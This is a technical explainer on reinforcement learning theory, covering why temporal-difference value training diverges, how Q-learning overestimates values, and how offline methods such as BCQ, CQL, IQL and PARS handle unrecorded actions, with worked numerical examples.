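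f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · [ K(X, X) − γK(X′, X) ]⁻¹ · ( r + γf₀(X′) − f₀(X) )

For ordinary regression on targets y, the formula was

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · ( y − f₀(X) )

The terms f₀(x) and K(x, X) are the same in both formulas. In the last bracket, r + γf₀(X′) replaces y, so the target now includes the initial function's values at the next pairs. The term −γK(X′, X) in the middle accounts for how the targets move during training. If γ is zero, the TD formula becomes regression on the immediate rewards.

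We can check this on the chain. In a table, training one entry doesn't change any other, so K is 1 between an entry and itself and 0 otherwise. We can ignore the transition out of state 3 because it doesn't affect the other two. Q(3, b) starts at 1 and the rest start at 0, so the initial TD errors are 0 for (1, a) and 0.9 for (2, a). The middle matrix has the rows (1, −0.9) and (0, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 1). The corrections are therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for (1, a) and 0.9 for (2, a), as before.

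The formula also gives the average and variance over initialisations. Initial outputs average to zero, so the average trained value depends only on the rewards, the recorded transitions, the policy's next actions, the discount factor and the kernel. In the chain, this average is zero, halfway between 0.81 and −0.81. The variance comes from the part of f₀(x) that the kernel cannot reconstruct from f₀(X) − γf₀(X′), the initial value of each recorded pair minus the discounted initial value of its successor. The rewards do not appear in the variance, so the size of the targets does not affect it, as in regression.

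Unlike regression in this limit, however, TD learning does not always bring the variance to zero at every training input. If the initial entries of the table are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the trained Q(1, a) has a standard deviation of 0.81 across runs, even though (1, a) is in the record. Different seeds can therefore lead to different values for an action the agent has tried many times, if the policy later reaches an action the agent has not tried.

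The derivation assumes a fixed record, a fixed policy and very small training steps that each use all the data. Most agents change their policy and add new experience to the record as they learn. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes the usual kernel assumptions as inconsistent with common reinforcement learning practice and proposes a version for deep Q-learning.

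### When training never settles

The formula describes the value estimates after TD training has converged, but TD training does not always converge. Zanger and colleagues therefore require the middle matrix, K(X, X) − γK(X′, X), to be positive definite. For a single transition, this matrix is one number, which must be positive.

Training value estimates on other value estimates can diverge even with a single parameter, w. Suppose that the model assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. Neither state brings any reward, so the correct value of both is zero. Starting from w = 1, the first state has value 1 and target 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the TD error is 0.8 and w rises to 1.08. This update raises the first state's value by 0.08 but its target by 0.144, so the error grows to 0.864. Each update on this transition multiplies w by 1.08,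 and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

The kernel K is 1 × 1 = 1 between the first state and itself, and 2 × 1 = 2 between the second state and the first. The middle matrix is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so each step multiplies the TD error by 1 − 0.1 × (−0.8) = 1.08. With a discount factor of 0.4, the middle matrix would be +0.2, and each step would shrink the error by 2%.

Putting −0.8 into the closed form gives the correct value of zero for both states. The solution w = 0 satisfies the Bellman equation, but training moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. We therefore have to check the sign of the middle matrix separately. With many transitions, this means checking its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches particular patterns of TD errors. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, the corresponding pattern grows.

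The mix of data can determine the sign. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a similar example in which the second state leads back to itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, an update in the second state has a target of 1.8w and a prediction of 2w, so it multiplies w by 0.96. If the process simply ran, it would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second, so almost all updates would shrink w. But if more than about a third of the updates come from the first state, w grows. The lecture note takes 99% of the data from the first state and uses a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the number −0.97, so w grows.

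### The deadly triad

Leemon Baird published a well-known example of such divergence in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state, and the training data are drawn uniformly from the states instead of by following the policy. Repeated Q-learning updates then make the weights of a linear model grow without limit. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy with showing in 1997 that Q-values can also diverge with nonlinear models such as neural networks.

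Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination behind these failures the deadly triad: function approximation (a model with shared parameters in place of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one being evaluated). According to the economics survey, any two of the three are safe together. Its example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that combined a network with bootstrapping but learned from games played by its own current policy.

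That rule is too strong for neural networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into two parts, one for off-policy data and one for the curvature of the network's output as a function of its parameters. In a linear model the curvature is zero, so only the off-policy part can fail. In a neural network the curvature part can fail too, so the network can become unstable even with data from its own policy.

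Baird also proposed fixing this by including the slope of the target in the gradient step. In the example with w and 2w, the method minimises half the squared TD error, ½(0.8w)², and each step multiplies w by 0.936. The method is guaranteed to converge, but in general to a different solution from TD learning.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games, kept all three parts of the triad and added two stabilisers. A replay buffer stores past experience and supplies random samples of it for training. A target network, an older copy of the network that stays frozen between refreshes, supplies the values in the targets. In the example with w and 2w, refreshing the copy every ten steps reduces the growth over 100 steps from 2,200-fold to about 66-fold, but w still diverges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly credits DQN's success to additions that made training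 stable enough in practice without removing the instability.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, connected the triad to the neural tangent kernel. For a small step size α, one update changes the list of all Q-values by approximately

α · K · D · (targets − Q)

K represents function approximation, D holds the share of each state–action pair in the data, and the targets contain the bootstrapped values. A pair missing from the data has a share of zero, so in a table it keeps its initial value, as Q(3, b) did. In a network, K also changes the values of missing pairs, which can start a feedback loop. If training happens to raise these values slightly, the targets that include them rise, then the values of recorded pairs rise, and the values of the missing pairs rise again.

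Achiam and colleagues proved that a linear model is stable if the kernel links between different pairs are weak enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and evenly spread data, their condition requires the links from one pair to all the others to total at most 1/199 of its link to itself. They call this extremely restrictive, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a model that violates it may still train well. They also measured the kernels of untrained networks on simulated robot tasks. ReLU networks commonly had the strongest links between different pairs, and adding layers strengthened those links.

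They then designed a training method that cancels these links within each batch of data. Agents trained this way learned to control simulated robots without a target network, but training occasionally diverged with ReLU networks. Taking smaller steps fixed this but somewhat reduced performance.

### Measuring self-excitation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turned the stability condition into a quantity that one can track during training. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record without new trials. Let X* be the list of next states, each paired with the action that has the highest estimate there. As long as these actions stay the same, a small step of size η changes the list of TD errors u to

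(I + ηA) · u, where A = γK(X*, X) − K(X, X)

I is the identity matrix. A is the middle matrix of the closed form, with its sign reversed and X* in place of X′. Yue and colleagues call A's largest eigenvalue the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM, and predict divergence when it is positive. In the example with w and 2w, it is +0.8. When SEEM is positive, raising some pattern of predictions raises the matching targets even more, so the errors grow and the next step is larger.

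To test the measure, the team trained networks on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Higher discount factors gave a higher SEEM, and the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually exceeded one million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value.

The theory also predicts how the estimates grow. The growth is exponential in a linear model, where the kernel is constant, but in a ReLU network the kernel grows along with the weights. If the offsets are negligible, multiplying all the weights of a three-layer network by 10 multiplies its output by 1,000 and its kernel by 10,000, so each step has a larger effect than the one before. With plain gradient descent and two layers, the errors grow like 1/(1 − ct), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant, so they reach infinity after a finite number of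 steps.

Yue and colleagues checked this on a task where an agent moves around a plane and never receives a reward, so every correct value is zero. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on 100 random state–action pairs. Between steps 450 and 500, one divided by the size of the errors followed the line 0.87 − 0.00144t, where t is the step number. By extending the line to zero, they predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's outputs and parameters became undefined.

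Most practitioners use Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales the update to each parameter separately. With Adam, the theory predicts that the estimates grow more slowly, in proportion to tᴸ, where t is the number of training steps and L is the number of layers. The estimates of three-layer networks on D4RL grew roughly with the cube of t, so doubling the number of steps multiplied them by about eight.

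These growth laws assume that the highest-valued actions eventually stop changing and that the kernel then keeps the same proportions as it grows. Yue and colleagues observed this but could not explain it. The actions usually settled at the edge of the permitted range. The analysis also leaves out slowly updated target networks and agents that collect new data, since new transitions can change the kernel's proportions again.

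### Why layer normalisation lowers the measure

The links to distant inputs are strong because ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. For the model f(x) = wx, a step that raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.1 raises it at x = 10 by 1. The values w and 2w in the earlier example are this model's predictions at x = 1 and x = 2. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that in a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units, a change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). They also proved that the kernel between an input and a scaled-up copy grows without limit as the scale increases.

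Layer normalisation removes this growth. For each input, it subtracts the average of a hidden layer's signals from each signal and divides by their standard deviation. The signals (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Far from the data, moving further in the same direction therefore hardly changes the normalised signals. Yue and colleagues proved that, with layer normalisation, the kernel between a given input and any other input stays below a fixed bound, however far apart they are. In their two-dimensional test, the kernel declined with distance from the reference point.

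To see why this helps, suppose that the list of slopes had the same length at every input. Then K(x′, x) could never exceed K(x, x), so for a single transition K(x, x) − γK(x′, x) would be at least (1 − γ)K(x, x), which is positive. With many transitions, links that are harmless individually can still be harmful together, so Yue and colleagues describe their argument that layer normalisation lowers SEEM as intuitive rather than rigorous.

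In a somewhat different setting, Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning with off-policy data converges without a target network if the value network has layer normalisation, is wide enough and has a suitable penalty on its weights. The normalisation limits the size of the signals whichever policy produced the data, and the penalty removes the instability that remains in the last layer. In Baird's example, normalisation removed most of the instability, and only a small penalty was needed. A large penalty on all the weights could stabilise training by itself, but it would pull the values towards zero.

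Gallici and colleagues add that convergence does not make the values correct. The chain illustrates the difference between convergence and correctness, since both of its tables have converged. Layer normalisation can stop estimates from diverging, but it provides no information about what happens after action b.

The stabilising effect of layer normalisation matters most when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL data sets and trained several offline methods with and without it. Normalisation raised the total score of conservative Q-learning, a method designed to avoid overestimates, from about 50 to 300. With all the data, it made little difference.

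Layer normalisation also reduced the need to constrain the agent to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which is another way to prevent divergence. When a four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze, a weak constraint led to a decent score at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. With a strong constraint, the robot never learned to leave the maze, because most of the recorded attempts were poor. The weak constraint worked once the network had layer normalisation. Across six maze tasks, adding it raised the average score from 29.6 to 73.1. Training the policy more often on successful attempts brought the score to 80.8.

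Other common additions were less reliable. In a walking task, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not prevent divergence. Batch normalisation, which computes its averages across a batch of inputs instead of within one input, kept SEEM low at first, but SEEM later rose and the estimates swung widely. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that training was stable when the value network used stored averages to evaluate the policy's actions, but performance was much worse when it used averages from the current batch.

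Gallici and colleagues used their result to build PQN, a simpler form of deep Q-learning that has no target network or large replay buffer. On 57 Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex successor to DQN, while training up to 50 times faster. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the games.

The theory of stability is incomplete outside these settings. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) reports that most research on normalisation concerns off-policy learning, and that results with on-policy data are mixed. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) studies agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total, and leaves overcoming the deadly triad in that setting to future work.

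### How TD training changes generalisation

Weaker links between states make training more stable, but they also make it harder for a network to generalise from one state to another. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that TD training itself tends to weaken these links.

TD learning corrects some errors faster than others. Suppose two states alternate and the discount factor is 0.99. If both value estimates are 1 too low, both targets are 0.99 too low, so the TD errors are only 0.01. If one estimate is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, each target is off by 0.99 in the opposite direction from the estimate it updates, so the TD errors are 1.99 in size. When the values are stored in a table, TD learning therefore corrects the difference between them 199 times as fast as their average. Monte Carlo targets do not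 contain the estimates, so training on them corrects both at the same speed.

TD learning generally fits the parts of the value function that change sharply from one state to the next first, and the smooth parts last. Neural networks in ordinary regression tend to fit the smooth parts of their target first. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting sharply changing targets early trains a network to treat neighbouring states separately, and that the network continues to do so.

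To measure the effect, they took one training step on each of many transitions, starting from the same network every time, and recorded how the values of all the sampled states changed. They summarised the results in a number called the update rank, which is high when each step changes only one value, as in a table, and low when every step changes all the values in the same proportions. On Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents started low and had risen significantly after five million frames. It stayed low in agents that received no rewards.

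The team also studied agents with separate networks for values and actions on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The value network had a markedly higher update rank than the network that chose the actions, at least early in training.

Strong and weak links can both cause problems for actions outside the record. In the chain, a network with weak links would leave Q(3, b) near its initial value, and Q(1, a) would settle at a number that depends on the random seed. With strong links, training on states 1 and 2 would also change Q(3, b), which could bring it closer to the truth or start the feedback loop that Achiam and colleagues describe.

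Lyle and colleagues recover some of the lost generalisation through distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of the trained one. Because these outputs are fixed, the new network never trains on the jagged targets of the early phase. On Atari games, distilled networks kept the same action more often than the originals when the researchers added noise to the screen image. On ProcGen, they trained agents on ten levels of each game and then distilled the agents' policies. The distilled networks did at least as well as the originals on unfamiliar levels, and significantly better in five games.

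However, distillation does not correct the values it copies. A new network trained on the finished chain would learn 0.81 or −0.81 for state 1, depending on which table it received.

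## What happens when the agent picks the action with the highest estimate

The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the targets in Q-learning also use the highest of several estimates. Even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the errors don't cancel out, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

### How the maximum turns scattered errors into overestimates

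Suppose an agent compares ten untried actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. It falls below zero only if all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. With 100 actions, the highest estimate averages about 2.51.

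Suppose the agent also has an action that it has tried many times and correctly values at 1. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten worthless actions looks better, so the agent takes a worthless action instead. With 100 worthless actions, this is practically certain. Choosing the highest estimate favours actions with large errors, which tend to be the actions with the least data.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, trace the first analysis of this effect to Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz in 1993. If m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

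ε · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

For ten actions this is 0.82ε. A Q-learning target multiplies it by the discount factor γ.

Thrun and Schwartz attributed the errors to models too inflexible to match the true values. In 2010, van Hasselt argued that random outcomes can have the same effect even when a table stores the values. Van Hasselt and colleagues then proved a bound that holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they aren't random or independent. If m actions are equally good, and the errors add up to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, with two actions and errors of +1 and −1, C is 1 and the highest estimate is exactly 1 too high.

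The bias is largest when the actions are about equally good. If one of the ten is really worth 5 more than the rest, standard normal errors almost never change the choice, and the bias practically disappears. Overestimating every action by the same amount would also do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. But errors usually differ between actions, and training on other estimates makes these errors larger. Suppose all rewards are zero, every state has ten actions, and each estimate equals its target plus a fresh standard normal error. The average estimate then settles at about 13.9 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99.

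Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that overestimation can occur without any randomness. In their example, a state s is a number between −6 and 6, and ten actions all have the same true value in each state, such as sin(s). For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at the whole-number states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten polynomials differed mainly in the gaps, and the highest of their estimates was above the true value in almost every state. With a different true value function, polynomials flexible enough to pass through all the sampled points led to more overestimation than stiffer ones, because they were less accurate between the points. The researchers always kept the two end states so that no polynomial had to extrapolate, which shows that gaps inside the range of the data are enough to cause overestimation.

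### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value for the target:

target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

In the example with ten worthless actions, choosing the action with the highest estimate in the first set gives an estimate that is 1.54 too high on average. The second set has its own errors, which didn't affect the choice, so its estimate for that action averages 0.

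This works only to the extent that the errors in the two sets are independent. If half the variance of the errors is common to both, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is still too high by 0.77 on average. Networks trained on the same record can easily share errors, for instance by continuing the same upward trend beyond the data.

Double DQN, the version of double Q-learning for deep networks, avoids training a second network. It estimates the chosen action's value with the target network, an older copy of the main network that DQN already keeps. Right after each refresh the two networks are identical, so the method is ordinary Q-learning again. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the overestimation bias as only partly removed.

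Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. Overestimation was not always harmful, since DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating the value of its own policy. Double DQN only partly corrects the overestimation, but it raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. When the games began from positions taken from human play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

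### Why new trials correct some errors and a fixed record corrects none

An agent that can act will try the actions it overrates. Suppose action A is worth 5 and is estimated accurately, while action B is worth 2 but is estimated at 8. The agent takes B and receives 2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for B falls to 7.4, then to 6.86, and after seven trials it is below 5. The agent then returns to A, having received 21 points less than if it had taken A each time.

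Only exploration can correct an underestimate. If action C is worth 9 but has an estimate of 3, an agent that always takes the highest estimate never tries C, so it never learns that the estimate is too low.

An offline agent learns from a fixed record and takes no actions during training. If the record contains only action A, training on A changes the network and can therefore change the estimates for B and C, but no outcome of B or C ever corrects them. If B wrongly ends up with the highest estimate, the trained agent takes B every time. An online agent with the same error would try B during training and could use the outcome to correct its estimate.

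Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, described this asymmetry and introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that value learning assigns to state-action pairs missing from the record. They list three causes. The relevant pair may be absent. The record may contain too few transitions to show how often each next state follows. And training weights pairs by their frequency in the record, so a rare pair gets little weight even if the new policy would use it all the time.

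An agent may fail to learn the best policy even from a record of perfect behaviour. In a small example with two states, the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 0. The best policy alternates, taking action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, and the record contains exactly these two moves. Fujimoto and colleagues applied an older method that estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With one example of each action, it gives each action the same value in both states. If γ is 0.9, action 1 gets 5.26 and action 0 gets 4.74. Both values are correct for the recorded moves, but the agent now takes action 1 in state 1 too, because its estimate is higher, and earns no reward there.

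### Experiments with fixed records

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a method for actions that are continuous quantities such as motor forces. A value network rates actions, and a policy network learns to output the action with the highest rating, since no program can list all the possible forces and compare them. The researchers trained a new agent on three kinds of record, each with about a million steps:

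| Record | How the data arose | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another agent did while it learned, with strong random noise added to its actions | Highly unstable values and poor performance |
| Concurrent | The experience of another agent learning at the same time, with both agents training on the same data | Large gap to the other agent in every trial |
| Imitation | The actions of a fully trained expert | Rapidly diverging values and failure to learn |

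The concurrent test is the most striking because both agents used the same method and data, but only one controlled what was recorded. In the imitation test, the agent failed even though every recorded action was good. Because the data contained no bad actions, nothing kept the network from overrating them, and the agent soon preferred them to the expert's actions.

DDPG did learn well from some fixed records. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, 5,000 random steps were enough, since random actions cover most of what can happen there. Atari games are much larger, and in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing methods trained on the record of a single policy did worse than both that policy and an ordinary DQN agent that collected its own data by playing.

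*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended the concurrent test to 57 Atari games. An active Double DQN agent played, and a passive one trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The two differed only in their initial weights, yet the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. The networks tended to agree about the actions the active agent usually took and agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

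To test whether bootstrapping caused the problem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. The passive network no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Even correct targets cover only recorded actions, and a network can rank the other actions wrongly even if its values are not too high overall. If it estimates a bad action's value as slightly higher than the best action's, the agent takes the bad action.

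In a stricter test, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy further on those games. The copy started with a good policy, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned from recorded returns alone, with no maximum or other estimate in the targets. A skilled agent rarely makes bad moves, so its games provide little data about them, and the copy's value estimates for those moves drifted with further training.

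The passive agents did relatively better when the active agents took more random actions, which made the data more varied. When 10% to 20% of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. More training on the same data widened the gap.

### The drift towards extreme actions

Errors at untried actions can be systematic. ReLU networks tend to extend an upward trend in a straight line, so the most extreme action often gets the highest estimate.

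*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this drift. For a given state, the study separates unrecorded actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones from those outside it. If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the recorded commands are near −0.4 and near 0.3, then 0 is inside the hull because there are recorded commands on both sides of it, and 0.9 is outside. The hull is more useful here than for photographs because an action usually consists of far fewer numbers.

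The researchers first trained a value network on D4RL records of simulated robots, using only recorded actions in the targets. They then trained a policy to output the action with the highest estimate in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions, where 1 is the largest the robot can perform:

| Data set | Recorded actions | Highest-rated action | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
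| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The highest-rated actions were almost always at the limit of what the robot could do. The measurement doesn't show how bad these actions were, and full force is sometimes the right choice. But the same pattern occurred in robots with quite different tasks, which suggests that it comes from the network more than from the tasks.

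Layer normalisation can stop value estimates from diverging, but it made almost no difference here. It limits how high the estimates can go, while the choice of action depends only on which estimate is highest. If the estimate is 10 at the edge of the data and rises to 10.1 at the action limit, the agent still chooses the action limit, even though the estimate is well bounded. The problem gets worse with many motors, because an upward slope along any one of them is enough to move the chosen action away from the data.

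Offline learning methods have to replace the missing outcomes with an assumption. The main families differ in what they assume and in which good actions they give up as a result.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the record. To compute a training target for a next state s′, it

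1. draws ten candidate actions from a generative model, a network trained to imitate the recorded actions in each state;
2. lets a second network shift each candidate slightly, by at most a fixed amount Φ, towards a higher estimate;
3. rates each candidate with two value networks and mixes the two ratings, with a weight of 75% on the lower one;
4. puts the highest mixed rating into the target.

In BCQ, the agent chooses among candidate actions similar to those in the record, each of which can be shifted slightly. BCQ ranges from imitating the record, with one candidate and no shift, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited candidates and shifts. When the researchers raised Φ, the limit on the size of the shift, in the imitation test, the value estimates became less stable and performance dropped.

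The method can do better than the behaviour it learns from by combining parts of different episodes. Suppose one recorded episode earns 1 before reaching a junction and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing before it and 10 afterwards. Without discounting, following the first episode to the junction and the second from there earns 11, although neither episode earned more than 10. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, with a table of values, the constrained method finds the best policy made up of recorded actions if each action always has the same result and the record contains whole episodes. That policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour from every recorded state.

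BCQ was the only method in their experiments that matched or beat the recorded behaviour on every task. For one record, the researchers replaced an expert's actions with random ones 30% of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than this noisy demonstrator. On the clean expert record, plain imitation did best.

BCQ relies on good actions lying close to recorded ones, so if the best treatment is one that no doctor gave, BCQ will not recommend it. It also needs a faithful generative model. With slightly different settings, BCQ occasionally became unstable on one task, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the model proposed actions unlike the recorded ones. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that the behaviour behind a real record can be hard to reconstruct, and that strict constraints keep such methods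 from finding the best policy.

The theoretical guarantee also weakens over long tasks. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Frictional Q-Learning* that the known upper bound on the error of such methods grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the bound no longer rules out large ones.

TD3+BC, a simpler related method, trains the policy to maximize the estimate minus a penalty for the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It needs no generative model, but the agent can still choose an unrecorded action if that action's estimate is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

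### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the estimates instead of restricting the choice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. In its most common form, the method minimises

α · average over recorded states of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²

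The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum. For estimates of 1, 2 and 5, it is 5.07. Minimising it mainly lowers the highest estimates, whichever actions they belong to. The next term raises the estimates of recorded actions, and the last term pulls them towards their targets as usual. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that in some state the recorded action is always a, with an estimate of 2, while the unrecorded action b has an estimate of 4. The slope of the penalty is +0.88 for b's estimate and −0.88 for a's, so a training step on the penalty lowers b's estimate and raises a's by the same amount. Only a has a target to hold its estimate in place. If the estimates were stored in a table, b's would soon drop below a's and then keep falling, ever more slowly.

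Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy does not exceed its true value. The proof for tables assumes that every action occurs at least occasionally in every recorded state, so it doesn't strictly cover missing actions. The guarantee is also only for the policy's average value, so individual estimates can still be too high.

In the version of CQL that the theorem covers, the penalty is larger for actions that are rarer in the record. If each case involves only one decision and α is 1, the penalty lowers the estimated value of a policy that always chooses the same action by 1/p − 1, where p is that action's recorded frequency. Suppose that doctors gave treatment A to 90% of similar patients and treatment B to 10%. The penalty is then 0.11 for always giving A and 9 for always giving B, so it can make A look better even if B is really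 better by 5.

CQL therefore assumes that rare or unrecorded actions are worse than they look. This helps the agent avoid serious mistakes when the assumption is right, and Kumar and colleagues often obtained two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on records that mixed several kinds of behaviour. But the agent misses good options when the assumption is wrong. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this excessive pessimism as a main weakness of the approach. They use several consecutive recorded steps in each target, which brings the estimates closer to the true values of the recorded behaviour, so the estimates need less artificial lowering.

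### Using only recorded actions in the targets

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates the value network on an unrecorded action during training. The simplest way to do this is to use the next recorded action in the target, but the network then learns the value of the recorded behaviour, including its mistakes. IQL instead aims to learn the value of the best recorded action, without computing a maximum.

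The method trains a second function, V(s), on the estimates Q(s, a) of the recorded actions. Its loss is a lopsided version of the squared loss. If Q is above V, the squared difference counts with weight τ, and if Q is below V, it counts with weight 1 − τ. Suppose that the record contains two equally common actions in a state, with estimates of 0 and 10. The best V then minimises

τ · (10 − V)² + (1 − τ) · V²

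and the solution is V = 10τ. With τ = 0.5, V is the average, 5. With τ = 0.9 it is 9, and it approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1.

The training target for Q is r + γ · V(s′), which involves no unrecorded action. Finally, the method trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), as *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes. In the example, with τ = 0.7 and β = 1, the action worth 10 gets a weight of about 20 and the action worth 0 gets about 0.001, so the policy imitates almost only the better one.

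IQL depends on good actions appearing often enough in the record. If the action worth 10 made up only a tenth of the cases, V would be 5 for τ = 0.9 and about 2 for τ = 0.7. A higher τ gives more weight to rare successes but also to estimates that are too high by chance, so the overestimation caused by taking a maximum can return even within the record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes 0.7 as a balance between the two. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ cut the total score by 16.2%, and not rescaling rewards cut it by 17.2%.

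IQL also extrapolates to some extent, because its policy is a neural network that has to produce actions in states the recorded data doesn't contain.

### Penalising impossible actions

The study that measured the drift towards extreme actions also proposed PARS, a method to counter it. PARS uses two techniques meant to make the estimates fall, or at least stop rising, outside the hull of the recorded actions.

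PARS first multiplies all rewards by a constant, up to 1,000 or so, and uses layer normalisation in the value network. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between actions, which weakens the neural tangent kernel between recorded actions and those outside the hull. The network's outputs start near zero, and training raises the estimates of recorded actions towards large positive targets, while the estimates outside the hull rise less. This argument depends on positive targets, because if all returns were negative, an estimate left near zero would be higher than the estimate of any recorded action.

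Next, PARS trains the network on actions that the agent cannot perform. If a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, the method samples commands between 100 and 200 and between −200 and −100, or ten times further out. It adds a second term to the loss:

average over the record of ( Q(s, a) − target )² + α · average over impossible actions of ( Q(s, a) − Q_min )²

Q_min is the return from receiving the smallest possible reward forever, r_min/(1 − γ), multiplied by the reward scale. For a smallest reward of −1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a scale of 1, it is −100. The agent can never send the command 150, so a wrong value there does no direct harm, but the low value also lowers the estimates for commands on the way to 150. Samples just beyond the limit worked less well, probably because they also lowered the estimates for actions the agent can take.

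Like CQL, PARS assumes that actions beyond the data are no better than the best recorded ones. This assumption can lead to inaccurate estimates, as one of the study's own illustrations shows. In that example, the true value equals the distance from the centre times the reward scale, and the network is trained only on points within 0.5 of the centre. Scaled rewards and layer normalisation made its predictions further out lower than those near the data, even though the true value keeps rising. The researchers accept this kind of error because an offline agent cannot check whether the value really rises beyond the data.

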